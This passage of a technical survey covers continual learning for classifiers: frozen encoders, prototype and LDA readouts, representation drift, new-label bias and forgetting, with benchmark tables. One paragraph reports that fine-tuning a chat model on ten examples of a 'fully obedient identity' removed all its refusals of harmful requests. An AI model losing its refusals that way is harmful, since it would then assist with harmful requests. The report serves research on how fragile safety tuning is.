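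Kim and Baek estimate the factor for each label from how similar its images are to each other, and lengthen the prototype to compensate. They tested different strengths of this correction on 60 old aircraft types and 40 new ones, with five images for each new type.

| Strength of the correction | Accuracy on old labels | Accuracy on new labels | Accuracy on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 42.3% | 66.8% |
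| Half | 78.0% | 56.9% | 69.6% |
| Full | 67.7% | 68.5% | 68.0% |

The encoder was the same in every row, but the old labels still lost 15 points between the first row and the last. This is because lengthening the new labels' prototypes causes more of the old labels' items to be assigned to new labels. Keeping the space fixed doesn't determine how long the new prototypes should be. The loss is also hard to see in the overall accuracy, which differs by only 1.2 points between the first and last rows.

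### When labels share a covariance

Nearest class mean treats all directions in the space alike. But examples of one label often scatter widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a given distance can mean more in one direction than in another. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects for this with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the examples scatter around their prototypes. It assumes that all labels scatter in the same way, and measures distance in units of that scatter. In the form that Momeni, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Continual Learning Using a Kernel-Based Method Over Foundation Models*, use, this gives a linear readout with

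$$w_k = \Sigma^{-1} c_k, \qquad b_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, c_k \cdot \Sigma^{-1} c_k .$$

The labels now have something in common. When a new label arrives with $n$ examples, on top of $N$ earlier ones, the method updates the covariance to

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{N+n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(z_i - c)(z_i - c)^\top ,$$

where $c$ is the new label's prototype. The old prototypes stay put, but every old weight vector contains $\Sigma^{-1}$ and so changes.

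In the earlier example, the dog prototype is at (3, 4) and the truck prototype is at (4, 0). Suppose the old labels' photographs have a variance of 1 both horizontally and vertically. Photograph C, at (4, 2.3), has a squared distance of 3.89 from dog and 5.29 from truck, so the model labels it a dog. Someone then adds the label giraffe, far to the right, with as many photographs as all the old labels together. The giraffe photographs have a vertical variance of 7, which raises the shared vertical variance to 4, so squared vertical differences now count for a quarter as much. Photograph C's squared distances become 1.72 from dog and 1.32 from truck. Adding giraffe has moved the border between dog and truck, and the model now labels the photograph a truck.

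This movement usually shrinks as labels accumulate, because if labels are of equal size, the hundredth contributes only a hundredth of the covariance. Hayes and Kanan expect it to cause gradual forgetting at most. They also tried a version that estimates the covariance from the first labels and then keeps it fixed, which makes the invariance exact again. Restricted scoring gives the old answers when the covariance is fixed, so any change in those answers under an updated covariance measures the effect of the update.

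Giving every label its own covariance also restores the invariance, because each score then depends only on that label's statistics. But Hayes and Kanan calculate that for 1,000 labels and 512 dimensions, this would require 1,000 matrices of 512 by 512 instead of one. According to *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2023), estimating such matrices well in high dimensions also requires many examples per label.

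### Kernels and random projections

A linear readout can only draw flat borders, and some labels need curved ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore expand each vector before applying LDA, in a method they call kernel linear discriminant analysis (KLDA). It turns the vector $z$ into $D$ new features,

$$\varphi_i(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(\omega_i \cdot z + \beta_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, D,$$

with $\omega_i$ drawn at random from a normal distribution and $\beta_i$ drawn uniformly from 0 to $2\pi$. With enough features, the dot product of two expanded vectors comes close to

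$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is near 1 for neighbours and near 0 for distant points. A flat border among the new features can then be a curved one in the original space. The method draws its random numbers once, before any label arrives, so the expansion never changes an old input's features. The shared covariance still does change, and with 5,000 features it has 25 million entries.

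A related approach replaces LDA with ridge regression. It too expands each vector into random features $h$, and then looks for weights that bring an example's score close to 1 for its right label and 0 for every other, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The solution is

$$w_k = P^{-1} \sum_{i \in S_k} h_i, \qquad P = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{all } i} h_i h_i^\top .$$

*Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives the update that adds new examples to $P$ without revisiting old ones. The result is the same as fitting ridge regression to all the data at once. But $P$ sums over every label's examples, so it has the same role as the covariance in LDA.

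| Readout | Weight vector of label $k$ | What a new label changes in the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | $2c_k$ | Nothing |
| Weight imprinting | $c_k$ scaled to length 1 | Nothing |
| LDA with a fixed covariance | $\Sigma^{-1} c_k$ | Nothing |
| LDA or KLDA with an updated covariance | $\Sigma^{-1} c_k$ | All of them, through $\Sigma$ |
| Random projection with ridge regression | $P^{-1} \sum h_i$ | All of them, through $P$ |

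Momeni and colleagues write that KLDA has no catastrophic forgetting, because it only collects statistics. The formulas guarantee that the final readout doesn't depend on the order of the labels, so learning them in sequence gives the same readout as learning them together. Adding a label can still change the readout, though, and move some old items from one old label to another.

### Labels added as text

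Image-text models such as CLIP have a text encoder as well as an image encoder. To add the label "wolf", a user encodes a phrase such as "a photo of a wolf" and uses the resulting vector as the label's weight vector. Each text vector depends only on its own description, so adding a label leaves comparisons between the old labels exactly as they were. Rewriting the old descriptions along with the new ones could change those comparisons. Describing labels by contrast, as in "a dog, not a wolf", could also change them, because each new label would then require changes to the old descriptions.

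*Breaking Forgetting* (Kang, Qian and Lu, 2025) combines text with pictures, because a label's name alone may not convey what the thing looks like. A language model writes a fuller description of the new label, such as "a seagull with a red beak and grey feathers". An image generator, trained on the old labels' pictures and then frozen, turns the description into pictures. CLIP encodes these, and their mean becomes one prototype. The mean of five real pictures becomes another, and the final prototype is a weighted average of the two.

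This procedure does not alter the old labels. Yet on miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs, accuracy over all labels fell from 84.9% with the first 60 labels to 60.1% with 100. The overall figure alone gives little information about the old labels. It would be the same if old and new labels ended equally accurate, with the old ones losing 25 points, or if the old ones lost nothing and the new ones were right 23% of the time.

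### How accurate a frozen space can be

Momeni and Liu (2025), in *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning*, make the strongest case for leaving the space fixed. Their results come from the KLDA experiments of Momeni and colleagues, who used BART-base, a language model of modest size, as the encoder. The main test was CLINC, a set of short requests to a digital assistant with 150 labels for what the user wants. The labels arrived in ten groups of 15. The table gives the final accuracy over all labels, on CLINC and on three other text collections. (Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned something, here including its encoder.)

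| Method | CLINC, 150 labels | Banking, 77 labels | DBpedia, 70 labels | HWU, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning, no protection | 42.1% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Nearest class mean, frozen encoder | 83.6% | 71.1% | 75.7% | 73.3% |
| LDA, frozen encoder | 93.7% | 89.1% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| KLDA, frozen encoder | 95.9% | 92.2% | 94.1% | 87.3% |
| Joint fine-tuning | 95.3% | 91.4% | 94.8% | 88.6% |

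On CLINC, freezing the encoder and assigning each example to the nearest class mean gave twice the accuracy of sequential fine-tuning. Accounting for how the examples scatter closed most of the remaining gap to joint training, and the kernel added about two more points. The frozen space therefore already held nearly all the information needed to tell the 150 kinds of request apart, but classifying by nearest class mean did not make full use of it. KLDA's 0.6-point lead over joint training is too small to be meaningful, since it amounts to four or five of the 750 test questions and KLDA's own results varied by about as much from run to run. Training KLDA took about 10 seconds, against four minutes for joint fine-tuning.

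These are final accuracies. Momeni and colleagues don't report accuracy on the first 15 labels before and after the rest were added, but their design allows a rough bound on the loss. They assigned labels to groups at random, and KLDA's final readout doesn't depend on the order in which labels are added, so the first group should on average also end at about 95.9%. Its accuracy can't have started above 100%, so the average loss is at most about four points, which would be acceptable for many uses. For nearest class mean, the same reasoning allows a loss of up to 16 points.

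KLDA matches joint training less closely on photographs. Momeni and colleagues tested it with DINOv2, a family of image encoders trained on pictures without labels. With the larger of two versions, DINOv2-base, KLDA equalled joint fine-tuning on ten everyday categories and on 196 car models. It was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100, with 88.8% against 90.3%, and fell further behind on the 200 labels of TinyImageNet, with 83.2% against 86.4%. They conclude that image encoders don't yet provide features as general as those of language models. Still, KLDA on the larger frozen encoder was more accurate on TinyImageNet than joint training of the smaller one, which reached 81.3%. Someone who can't retrain an encoder may gain as much by starting with a better one, although switching encoders later would mean recomputing every prototype.

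### Harder pictures

Li and colleagues tested KLDA on collections chosen to be difficult. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar things, ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and OmniBenchmark covers 300 labels from many domains. All methods started from the same encoder, a vision transformer trained on the large labelled collection ImageNet-21k.

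| Method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | OmniBenchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prototypes, frozen encoder | 54.6% | 48.9% | 73.2% |
| KLDA, frozen encoder | 64.8% | 51.6% | 75.3% |
| Linear readout trained jointly, frozen encoder | 67.2% | 51.0% | 78.6% |
| Joint fine-tuning of the whole model | 83.7% | 61.0% | 82.3% |

KLDA scores 19 points below joint fine-tuning on ImageNet-R. The readout in the third row was trained on all the labels' data at once and still reached only 67.2%, so adding labels in sequence explains little of the gap. The frozen space doesn't separate drawings of different things well enough for these readouts, and training the encoder on those drawings improves the separation.

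A better readout recovers part of the difference. Li and colleagues used the first labels' data to select random features that reduced the remaining errors, and reached 70.1% on ImageNet-R with an untouched encoder. Adapting the encoder to the first group of labels and then freezing it gave 77.1% when labels arrived ten at a time. This adaptation happens before any new labels are added, so it causes no drift afterwards, but it relies on the first labels resembling the later ones.

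Accuracy on fine distinctions also varies between domains. Kim and Baek compare two methods that build prototypes on frozen CLIP features. Averaged over the successive additions, both methods were 76% to 79% accurate on car models but 48% to 50% accurate on aircraft types. Good results in one domain are therefore weak evidence that a method will work in another, even when both consist of photographs of vehicles.

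### Frozen protein encoders

Biologists often have to add labels. The standard catalogue of enzyme functions, the Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, had about 4,700 entries in the Swiss-Prot database in 2018 and more than 5,000 in 2024. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (Gao, 2026) tested nine methods of adding labels on five frozen protein encoders, using one set of 348 labels and another of 4,788. No method was reliable across encoders. The table shows two of the methods on two encoders: ESM2-650M, which reads a protein's sequence, and GearNet-Edge, which uses its three-dimensional structure. The last row gives results for a small network trained on the frozen vectors of all labels together.

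| Readout | ESM2-650M, 348 labels | GearNet-Edge, 348 labels | ESM2-650M, 4,788 labels | GearNet-Edge, 4,788 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection with ridge regression (RanPAC) | 74.3% | 21.8% | 82.2% | 26.1% |
| Prototypes with a shared covariance (FeCAM) | 75.0% | 43.4% | 55.8% | 37.7% |
| Joint training of the readout | 73.9% | 52.1% | 99.5% | 68.4% |

On ESM2-650M with 348 labels, both methods match joint training, much as KLDA did on text. With 4,788 labels they fall 17 and 44 points short of it, although the joint result shows that the frozen vectors contain almost all the information needed. On GearNet-Edge even joint training does poorly because of the encoder itself, and RanPAC scores far lower still. Gao used the same settings for every encoder, and tuning RanPAC for GearNet-Edge might have helped. But the untuned result is relevant because a team that adds labels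 one group at a time can't tune on labels it doesn't have yet.

The best choice of covariance also varied with the model and the label collection. In another comparison, on ESM2-650M with 348 labels, nearest class mean scored 13.0% with plain distance, 61.0% with a shared covariance and 54.1% with a covariance for each label. With 4,788 labels, separate covariances did best, at 84.9% against 78.5%. GearNet-Edge did better with a shared covariance in both collections. Gao suggests letting labels with similar scatter share a covariance and giving the others their own. Separate covariances also keep comparisons between old labels exactly fixed, unlike a shared one.

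Gao also measures loss on earlier labels directly, as the drop from a group's best accuracy to its final accuracy. For FeCAM on ESM2-650M, the drop was 5.8 points with 348 labels and 3.4 points with 4,788. Gao calls this forgetting, but it includes loss from competition between labels, because the test chooses among all the labels learned so far. With a frozen encoder, competition may account for most of the drop. With 4,788 labels, FeCAM was only 58.7% accurate on each group just after learning it, so it had less accuracy to lose, and the smaller drop doesn't show that the model was better.

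### Does the space ever need retraining?

Momeni and Liu argue that a model which keeps learning new labels doesn't necessarily have to learn new features. Changing the features without the old data damages what depends on them. Giving each group of labels its own features avoids the damage, but then the same object has several representations and the model has to select one. They also cite some neuroscience studies that find activity in early sensory areas drifts while later stages maintain stable representations. They suggest that an adult who learns to recognise a new breed of dog attaches a name to a new combination of familiar features, such as ear shape and fur. From this and the KLDA results, they conclude that the approach is ready for practical use.

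Bayle and colleagues object that freezing an encoder tacitly assumes its features will be enough for future labels. The training data determine which features of the input an encoder keeps and which it discards. If two inputs get the same vector, every readout must give them the same label. In their example, a model that only has to tell white horses from white unicorns needs only the horn, so it may discard the legs or mane that would separate a horse from a later label.

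In an extreme test, they generated 50,000 images of random noise and divided them into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels. A network trained on the raw pixels was right about 81% of the time, while a classifier trained on the vectors from ResNet-18, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, stayed close to chance. The pixels contained the information needed to separate the classes, but the encoder had removed it or at least left it in a form the classifier couldn't use. Because the task is artificial, this shows only that a frozen space can fail completely. The results on ImageNet-R and GearNet-Edge are better evidence of how much it fails on data that people care about.

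The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Momeni and Liu accept that an encoder may lack the features for a particular domain, and recommend fine-tuning it on a large body of unlabelled data from that domain before adding labels. The two sides still disagree about whether anyone can know in advance which domain that will be. *Source-Free Cross-Domain Continual Learning* (2025) reports a case where this matters. Unmodified KLDA did poorly on new, unlabelled data from a different domain, partly because it depended too heavily on the original encoder. Fine-tuning the encoder once labels are in use causes drift.

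### Labels that were not new to the encoder

In most of these experiments, the "new" labels are new to the readout but may not be new to the encoder. If the encoder's original training included the same categories, it has in effect been trained jointly on old and new labels before the experiment begins. A good result may then be weak evidence of how well the method handles labels that are new to the encoder too. Momeni and colleagues call this problem information leakage and raise it against earlier work that used encoders trained on labelled collections such as ImageNet-21k. They chose DINOv2 because its training used no labels.

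That removes the names of the categories but not necessarily the pictures. An encoder can learn to group pictures by car model without training on the models' names. Momeni and colleagues did not measure how much training on such pictures contributed to their results. Image-text models may also have trained on the names, because the descriptions paired with their training pictures may contain the words a user later adds as labels.

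How much this matters depends on the new labels. A shop that adds "toaster" to its catalogue benefits from an encoder trained on thousands of pictures of toasters, but a hospital that adds a newly discovered disease can't count on that benefit. Exposure to a category during training also doesn't guarantee accurate classification. The 200 labels in ImageNet-R are ordinary ImageNet categories, which the encoder's training had covered by name, and KLDA still misclassified more than a third of the renderings. A test on labels for things that first appeared after the encoder's training would separate the two effects, because neither their names nor their pictures could have been in the training data.

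## How further training damages old labels

If a frozen space can't separate the new labels well enough, one can train the encoder further, but this can do far more harm than good. On CLINC, training on each group of new labels in turn gave less than half the accuracy of joint training. The damage comes from changes to both the readout's weights and the vectors they score.

### One training step on a new label

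Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the right label $y$. The slope of this loss with respect to the score of label $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y],$$

where the last term is 1 for the right label and 0 for every other label. Training moves the scores against the slope. Each step therefore raises the right label's score and lowers every other label's score in proportion to its probability.

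Suppose that dog and cat are old labels, wolf is new, and a photograph of a wolf scores 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for wolf. The corresponding probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. A training step of size 1 on the scores changes the scores to about 1.33, 0.76 and 0.91, so wolf gains what the two old labels lose. After a second step the scores are 0.88, 0.50 and 1.61, and the model labels the photograph correctly.

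The trouble is that the step changes the readout's weights, which also score every other input. With a learning rate (step size) of $\eta$, one step on an example with vector $z$ changes the score of label $k$ for another input, with vector $z'$, by

$$\Delta s_k(z') = -\eta\,(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y])\; z \cdot z' .$$

If a photograph of a dog also scores 2, 1 and 0, and $z \cdot z'$ is half of $z \cdot z$, each step on the wolf photograph changes the dog photograph's scores half as much as the wolf photograph's. After five steps, the dog photograph scores 1.17 for dog and 1.28 for wolf, so the model labels it a wolf. Because the training data contains no dogs, no later step raises the dog score again, which results in new-label bias.

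The bias toward new labels can be total. In *Better Knowledge Retention Through Metric Learning*, Li, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2020) trained a network on odd handwritten digits until it got 98.6% of them right, then trained it on even ones. Afterward it got 98.6% of the even digits right and none of the odd ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on six kinds of animal fell from 64.0% to zero after the network learned four kinds of vehicle. Accuracy fell to zero because the readout had stopped choosing the old labels. Forgetting alone would have left the network guessing among ten labels, which would get 10% right.

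The formula suggests that the push on an old label should fade as its probability falls. In language models it often doesn't, because developers usually train them with Adam, a rule that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of its slope. If the slopes are tiny but always point the same way, Adam enlarges them into nearly full-sized steps. This happens to the output vector of a token that never appears in the new text. Han and colleagues measured the effect by training five language models on Korean text while freezing the output weights with the smallest slopes. This removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting without impairing the learning of Korean. Freezing the corresponding input weights made almost no difference, since a token's input vector has a nonzero slope only when the token occurs. Editing the output vectors after training reversed less than 5% of the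 forgetting.

Including a few old examples in the training data weakens the bias but does not remove it. In *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) consider a linear readout on a fixed encoder, trained with a small constant number of examples for each old label and many more for each new one. They prove that as new groups of labels keep arriving, the average probability the readout assigns to any old label on that label's own items tends to zero. However, the number of labels also grows without limit in their theorem, which would lower these probabilities anyway, so the result gives little indication of how fast a real classifier would deteriorate.

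### When the encoder moves too

The same training step also changes the encoder. For a linear readout, it moves the example's vector in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = w_y - \sum_k p_k w_k ,$$

towards the weight vector of the right label and away from the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The wolf photograph moves towards wolf and mostly away from dog. Because all inputs pass through the same encoder, photographs of dogs move as well, in directions that nothing in the training data controls. This is drift.

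Drift can bias a prototype readout towards new labels, even though the readout has no weights for training to push down. Xu and Krawczyk point out that the newest prototypes come from the current encoder and fit it, while the older ones are out of date.

Yu, Twardowski and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning*, showed that replacing the readout isn't enough. They trained an ordinary classifier on successive groups of labels, then assigned each image to the nearest stored prototype instead of using the network's readout. Accuracy fell about as much as it did with the readout. An encoder trained on triplets of images did better. This training pulls two images of the same label together and pushes an image of another label away. After six groups of bird species, the encoder's accuracy averaged 37.4% over the groups, compared with 11.4% for the ordinary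 classifier, but it had started at 84.1%.

### Estimating where the old prototypes went

If old examples are available, the remedy for stale prototypes is simple: encode the examples again and take new means. Yu and colleagues wanted a method that works without them. Their semantic drift compensation measures how far the current training examples have moved, and assumes that an old prototype would have moved like the examples near it. Let $\delta_i$ be the movement of current example $x_i$ during training. The method then moves the prototype $c_k$ by a weighted average of these movements:

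$$\delta_i = f_{\text{new}}(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i), \qquad \hat{c}_k = c_k + \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert f_{\text{old}}(x_i) - c_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma$ determines how quickly an example's influence falls with distance. After each new group of labels, the method applies another correction on top of the earlier ones.

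In the small example from the start, the dog prototype is at (3, 4). Suppose the new data are a wolf photograph at (3, 5), which moves one unit to the right during training, and a giraffe photograph at (5, 4), which moves one unit down. With $\sigma = 1$, their weights are 0.61 and 0.14, so the estimate moves the dog prototype to about (3.82, 3.82). The truck prototype, at (4, 0), is more than four units from either photograph. Because the formula divides by the total weight, the truck prototype still moves almost a full unit down, mostly because of the giraffe. An old label with no new examples nearby therefore gets a full-size correction from evidence that may be irrelevant.

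Even nearby examples are imperfect guides, because training moves wolves directly, to separate them from other labels, but moves dogs only as a side effect.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on 200 bird species and 100 kinds of flower, dividing each set into six groups. The table shows the average accuracy over the groups after training on the last one. Weight protection penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier labels.

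| Method | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, sequential training | 11.4% | 15.3% |
| Triplet training, old prototypes left in place | 37.4% | 29.1% |
| Triplet training, old prototypes moved by the estimate | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Pretrained encoder, frozen throughout | 52.1% | 73.6% |
| Encoder frozen after the first group | 50.3% | 76.9% |
| Triplet training with weight protection | 54.2% | 79.6% |
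| The same, with old prototypes moved by the estimate | 56.4% | 83.9% |

Moving the prototypes helped in both cases, but on its own it was less accurate than freezing the encoder, by about 40 points on flowers. Estimating the drift became worthwhile once weight protection had made it small. On CIFAR-100, where the first group contained half of the labels, Yu and colleagues found that methods without stored examples, including their own, did not significantly outperform an encoder frozen after that group.

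Later work helps explain why the correction is incomplete. In *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, Yi, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed the cloud of vectors belonging to each early label as pretrained models learned more of CIFAR-100. They used the Procrustes distance, which measures how much two shapes still differ after the best possible shift, rotation and rescaling. It passed 0.1, their rule-of-thumb limit for simple drift, at the second group and rose to between 0.35 and 0.40. The clouds had changed shape as well as position, and moving a single prototype can't correct a change of shape. The distance doesn't measure how much this change reduces accuracy, because a distorted cloud can still lie closest to its own mean.

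Xu and Krawczyk nevertheless report that, in recent benchmarks, drift compensation consistently beats its main alternative, training on artificial vectors drawn around the old prototypes. They attribute the gap to how those vectors are usually drawn, and say that drawing them better can close it.

### Lost information or a misplaced readout

When accuracy on old labels falls, the encoder may have stopped separating them, or it may still separate them in a way that the existing readout no longer matches. To find out which, researchers freeze the encoder after the later training, fit a new linear readout on old data and test it on old items. Any accuracy this restores was still recoverable from the vectors, and the rest is lost, at least to a linear readout.

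Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, did this with CIFAR-10, split into two groups of five labels. Training on the second group lowered accuracy on the first from about 85% to 64% with the old readout, but only from 85.8% to 80.1% with a refitted one. About three quarters of the apparent loss therefore came from a mismatch between the encoder and its old readout. They repeated the comparison at successive depths and found that the earlier layers had lost hardly anything and that the loss was concentrated in the last block before the readout.

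They then split CIFAR-100 into ten groups of ten labels, with these results for the first group.

| Network | Own readout, after group 1 | Own readout, after group 10 | Refitted readout, after group 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| 18 layers, four times wider | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| 101 layers | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

In these tests, each group had its own readout, and the model was given each image's group. New labels therefore never competed with old ones, and nothing in later training required the old readout to change. The 61-point fall in the first row is almost entirely due to drift. Refitting recovered 44 of those points, and the encoder had lost the other 17.

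In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call the fall in the model's own accuracy "shallow forgetting" and the fall that remains after refitting the readout "deep forgetting". They found a much larger gap between the two when all labels share one readout than when each group has its own, which is consistent with new-label bias adding to the mismatch.

Sequential training can also damage the encoder. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) reports that recent work places forgetting mainly in the last layer. But its own method, which protects the encoder, raised refitted accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a significant margin, so there was damage in the encoder to prevent.

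A refitted readout can also overstate how much the encoder has retained about the old labels. Frozen encoders often separate labels they never trained on, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from general features such as edges and textures. Lanzillotta and colleagues give a reason to suspect this. They measured how far the means of different labels extend into the part of the space that separates the current labels. Soon after training moved to a new group of labels, the old labels' means had shrunk almost to zero in that part of the space, like those of labels the network had yet to learn. A fair control would be to fit the same readout on an encoder that had never seen the old labels.

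In their theory, the old labels' means survive outside that part of the space, but they may still fade. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, multiplies these means by $1 - \eta\lambda$ each time, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, they would shrink to half their size after about 139,000 steps. The theory describes networks trained until their loss is practically zero, so it covers the slow decline after a switch to new labels better than the sudden fall at the beginning.

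*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tries a more limited repair, a linear transformation that realigns the drifted vectors with the old space. Readouts for the old labels then regain most, but not all, of their accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on a larger set of small photographs. This is compatible with the finding by Yi and colleagues that drift changes the shape of each label's cloud. A linear transformation can stretch and shear a cloud, which the Procrustes comparison doesn't allow, and readouts can give the right answers without every shape being restored.

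Anyone who has kept some old data can use this. Davari and colleagues trained a similar network with a loss that groups images by label, then computed fresh prototypes from only five images per old label. Accuracy on the first group was then 48.0%, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary network with its old readout. *Improving Representational Continuity via Continued Pretraining* (2023) reports that most of the advantage of popular protective methods disappeared when every method could use a small share of the data for adjustment at test time. A team that can refit its readout may therefore gain little from these methods.

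### Forgetting that a little retraining reverses

Language models can also fail to answer questions about facts they still store. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. The model was then taught about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

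To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers saved copies of it at different points and trained each for one pass on half of the old questions. They tested the copies on the other half, so that retraining could not supply the answers. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and still reached 96% after all the training on new people, so only about four points were truly lost. The model had stopped applying its knowledge to the questions and needed to relearn the task.

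Far less data can also cause damage. The same researchers took a chat model that refused every harmful request in a standard test and trained it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. It then refused none of the requests. Ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

Sometimes the forgetting partly reverses without any old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also used invented people. They split the possible cities, employers and other answers into two halves, using one for half of the old people (set A) and the other for the rest (set B). The new people's answers all came from B's half. The model's recall of A collapsed as training on the new people began. It then partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although no fact about A had reappeared, before slowly declining.

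Their explanation starts from the similarity of the questions. Every question about a hometown has much the same form, so a training step on one new person also changes the hidden vectors (the model's internal vectors) for all the others. If $\alpha$ is the overlap between two questions and $\bar\delta$ is the average slope of the loss with respect to the new people's hidden vectors, then every old vector $h$ moves at approximately the same rate:

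$$\dot{h} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta} .$$

At first, the model makes a similar error for all the new people, giving too much probability to answers from A's half. The shared movement corrects this by favouring answers from B's half for every question, including those about A. The A facts keep their positions relative to one another, but their correct answers now score lower than answers from B's half. This is new-label bias that arises inside the encoder, with the readout unchanged.

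The recovery depends on normalization, a step in language models that rescales each hidden vector to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a larger shared part leaves a smaller part to identify each person. When the model starts learning the new people individually, the shared shift interferes with that learning, so training removes it. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow, lasting loss.

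Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the scores of the A facts, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text, they removed the strongest direction from each weight update and recovered most of the old facts. Without this intervention, the model recovered the old facts only when the new ones were arbitrary. When it learned the makers of real products, the old facts never came back. The kind of product partly predicts the kind of maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Continued training therefore doesn't reliably bring old answers back.

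### Choosing the group and choosing within it

Restoring each old group's accuracy still leaves the problem of telling the groups apart. Suppose that labels arrive in groups and that label $j$ belongs to group $g$. The product rule of probability gives

$$P(j \mid x) = P(g \mid x)\; P(j \mid x, g),$$

so recognising a cat means recognising that the input belongs to the cats-and-dogs group and then choosing cat within it. Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, prove that good performance on both parts is necessary and sufficient for good class-incremental performance. The reason is easy to see from the loss. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

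$$-\ln P(j \mid x) = -\ln P(g \mid x) - \ln P(j \mid x, g),$$

and since neither term on the right can be negative, the total is small only when both are. According to *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023), the split holds for groups of any size. If labels arrive one at a time, the choice within the group is trivial and all the difficulty lies in choosing the group.

The CIFAR-100 results of van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest that sequential training damages the choice of group far more than the choice of label within the group. Sequentially trained networks were 61.4% accurate when given each image's group and 7.7% accurate without it. If both figures came from one network, it would have chosen the right group, out of ten, for only 13% of the images that it could classify within their group. The same calculation gives 63% for joint training. These are rough estimates because the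 networks behind each pair of figures were trained differently.

Kim and colleagues link the choice of group to out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. The choice would be easy if the part of the model that handles cats and dogs could tell that a cow is neither, but it was never trained to score cows low on both. Cows share fur and four legs with cats and dogs, and a feature that separates cats from dogs may not help tell cows from either. Later training on cows and horses doesn't fix this, because the training data no longer includes cats.

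Preventing all forgetting wouldn't solve this problem. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) randomly divided image collections into four parts, trained an encoder on each part in turn, and stored a copy after each. They then joined the vectors from all four copies and fitted one linear readout to them using all the data. This combination can't forget because it includes every copy. An encoder trained at each stage on all the data accumulated so far was still more accurate in every test, whether or not the training used labels.

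In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network first learned to tell odd from even digits in clean images, then small from large digits in noisy ones. The test was to tell odd from even in noisy images. Joint training did better than combining stored copies of the network, because it let the network learn features that served both tasks, which separate training can miss.

In the four-part experiments, every part contained all the labels, so the gap can't be due to training on some labels without the others. Hess and colleagues cite earlier studies that found a similar deficit when labels were introduced separately. They stress that the effect may be smaller than forgetting, and expect it to matter less for pretrained encoders that change only slightly. Even so, a method that prevents all forgetting may fall short of joint training.

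### Similar labels

In a training step on the readout, an old input's scores change in proportion to $z \cdot z'$, its overlap with the new example. If the two have nothing in common, the step doesn't change the old input's scores. If they overlap completely and should get the same answer, the step helps. This suggests that the damage should be greatest between these cases, when the inputs share some features but need different answers.

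Experiments and theory broadly agree that forgetting is usually worst when the new task is moderately similar to the old one. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu varied the similarity of a second task by mixing in data from the first. Forgetting was greatest at intermediate similarity. Dissimilar tasks did less harm only if the network's vectors for the two tasks differed, which happened when its first training had included both animals and objects. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) uses artificial tasks in which the similarity of the features and of the readouts can vary separately. Forgetting usually peaked at intermediate similarity of either, and for a given total similarity it was worst when the two were about equal.

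Forgetting does not always peak at intermediate task similarity. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) analyses a simple mathematical model in which this peak appears only when the model has far more parameters than it needs. High similarity consistently reduces forgetting in this model. *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (2023) shows that with several tasks, making two of them less alike can reduce forgetting.

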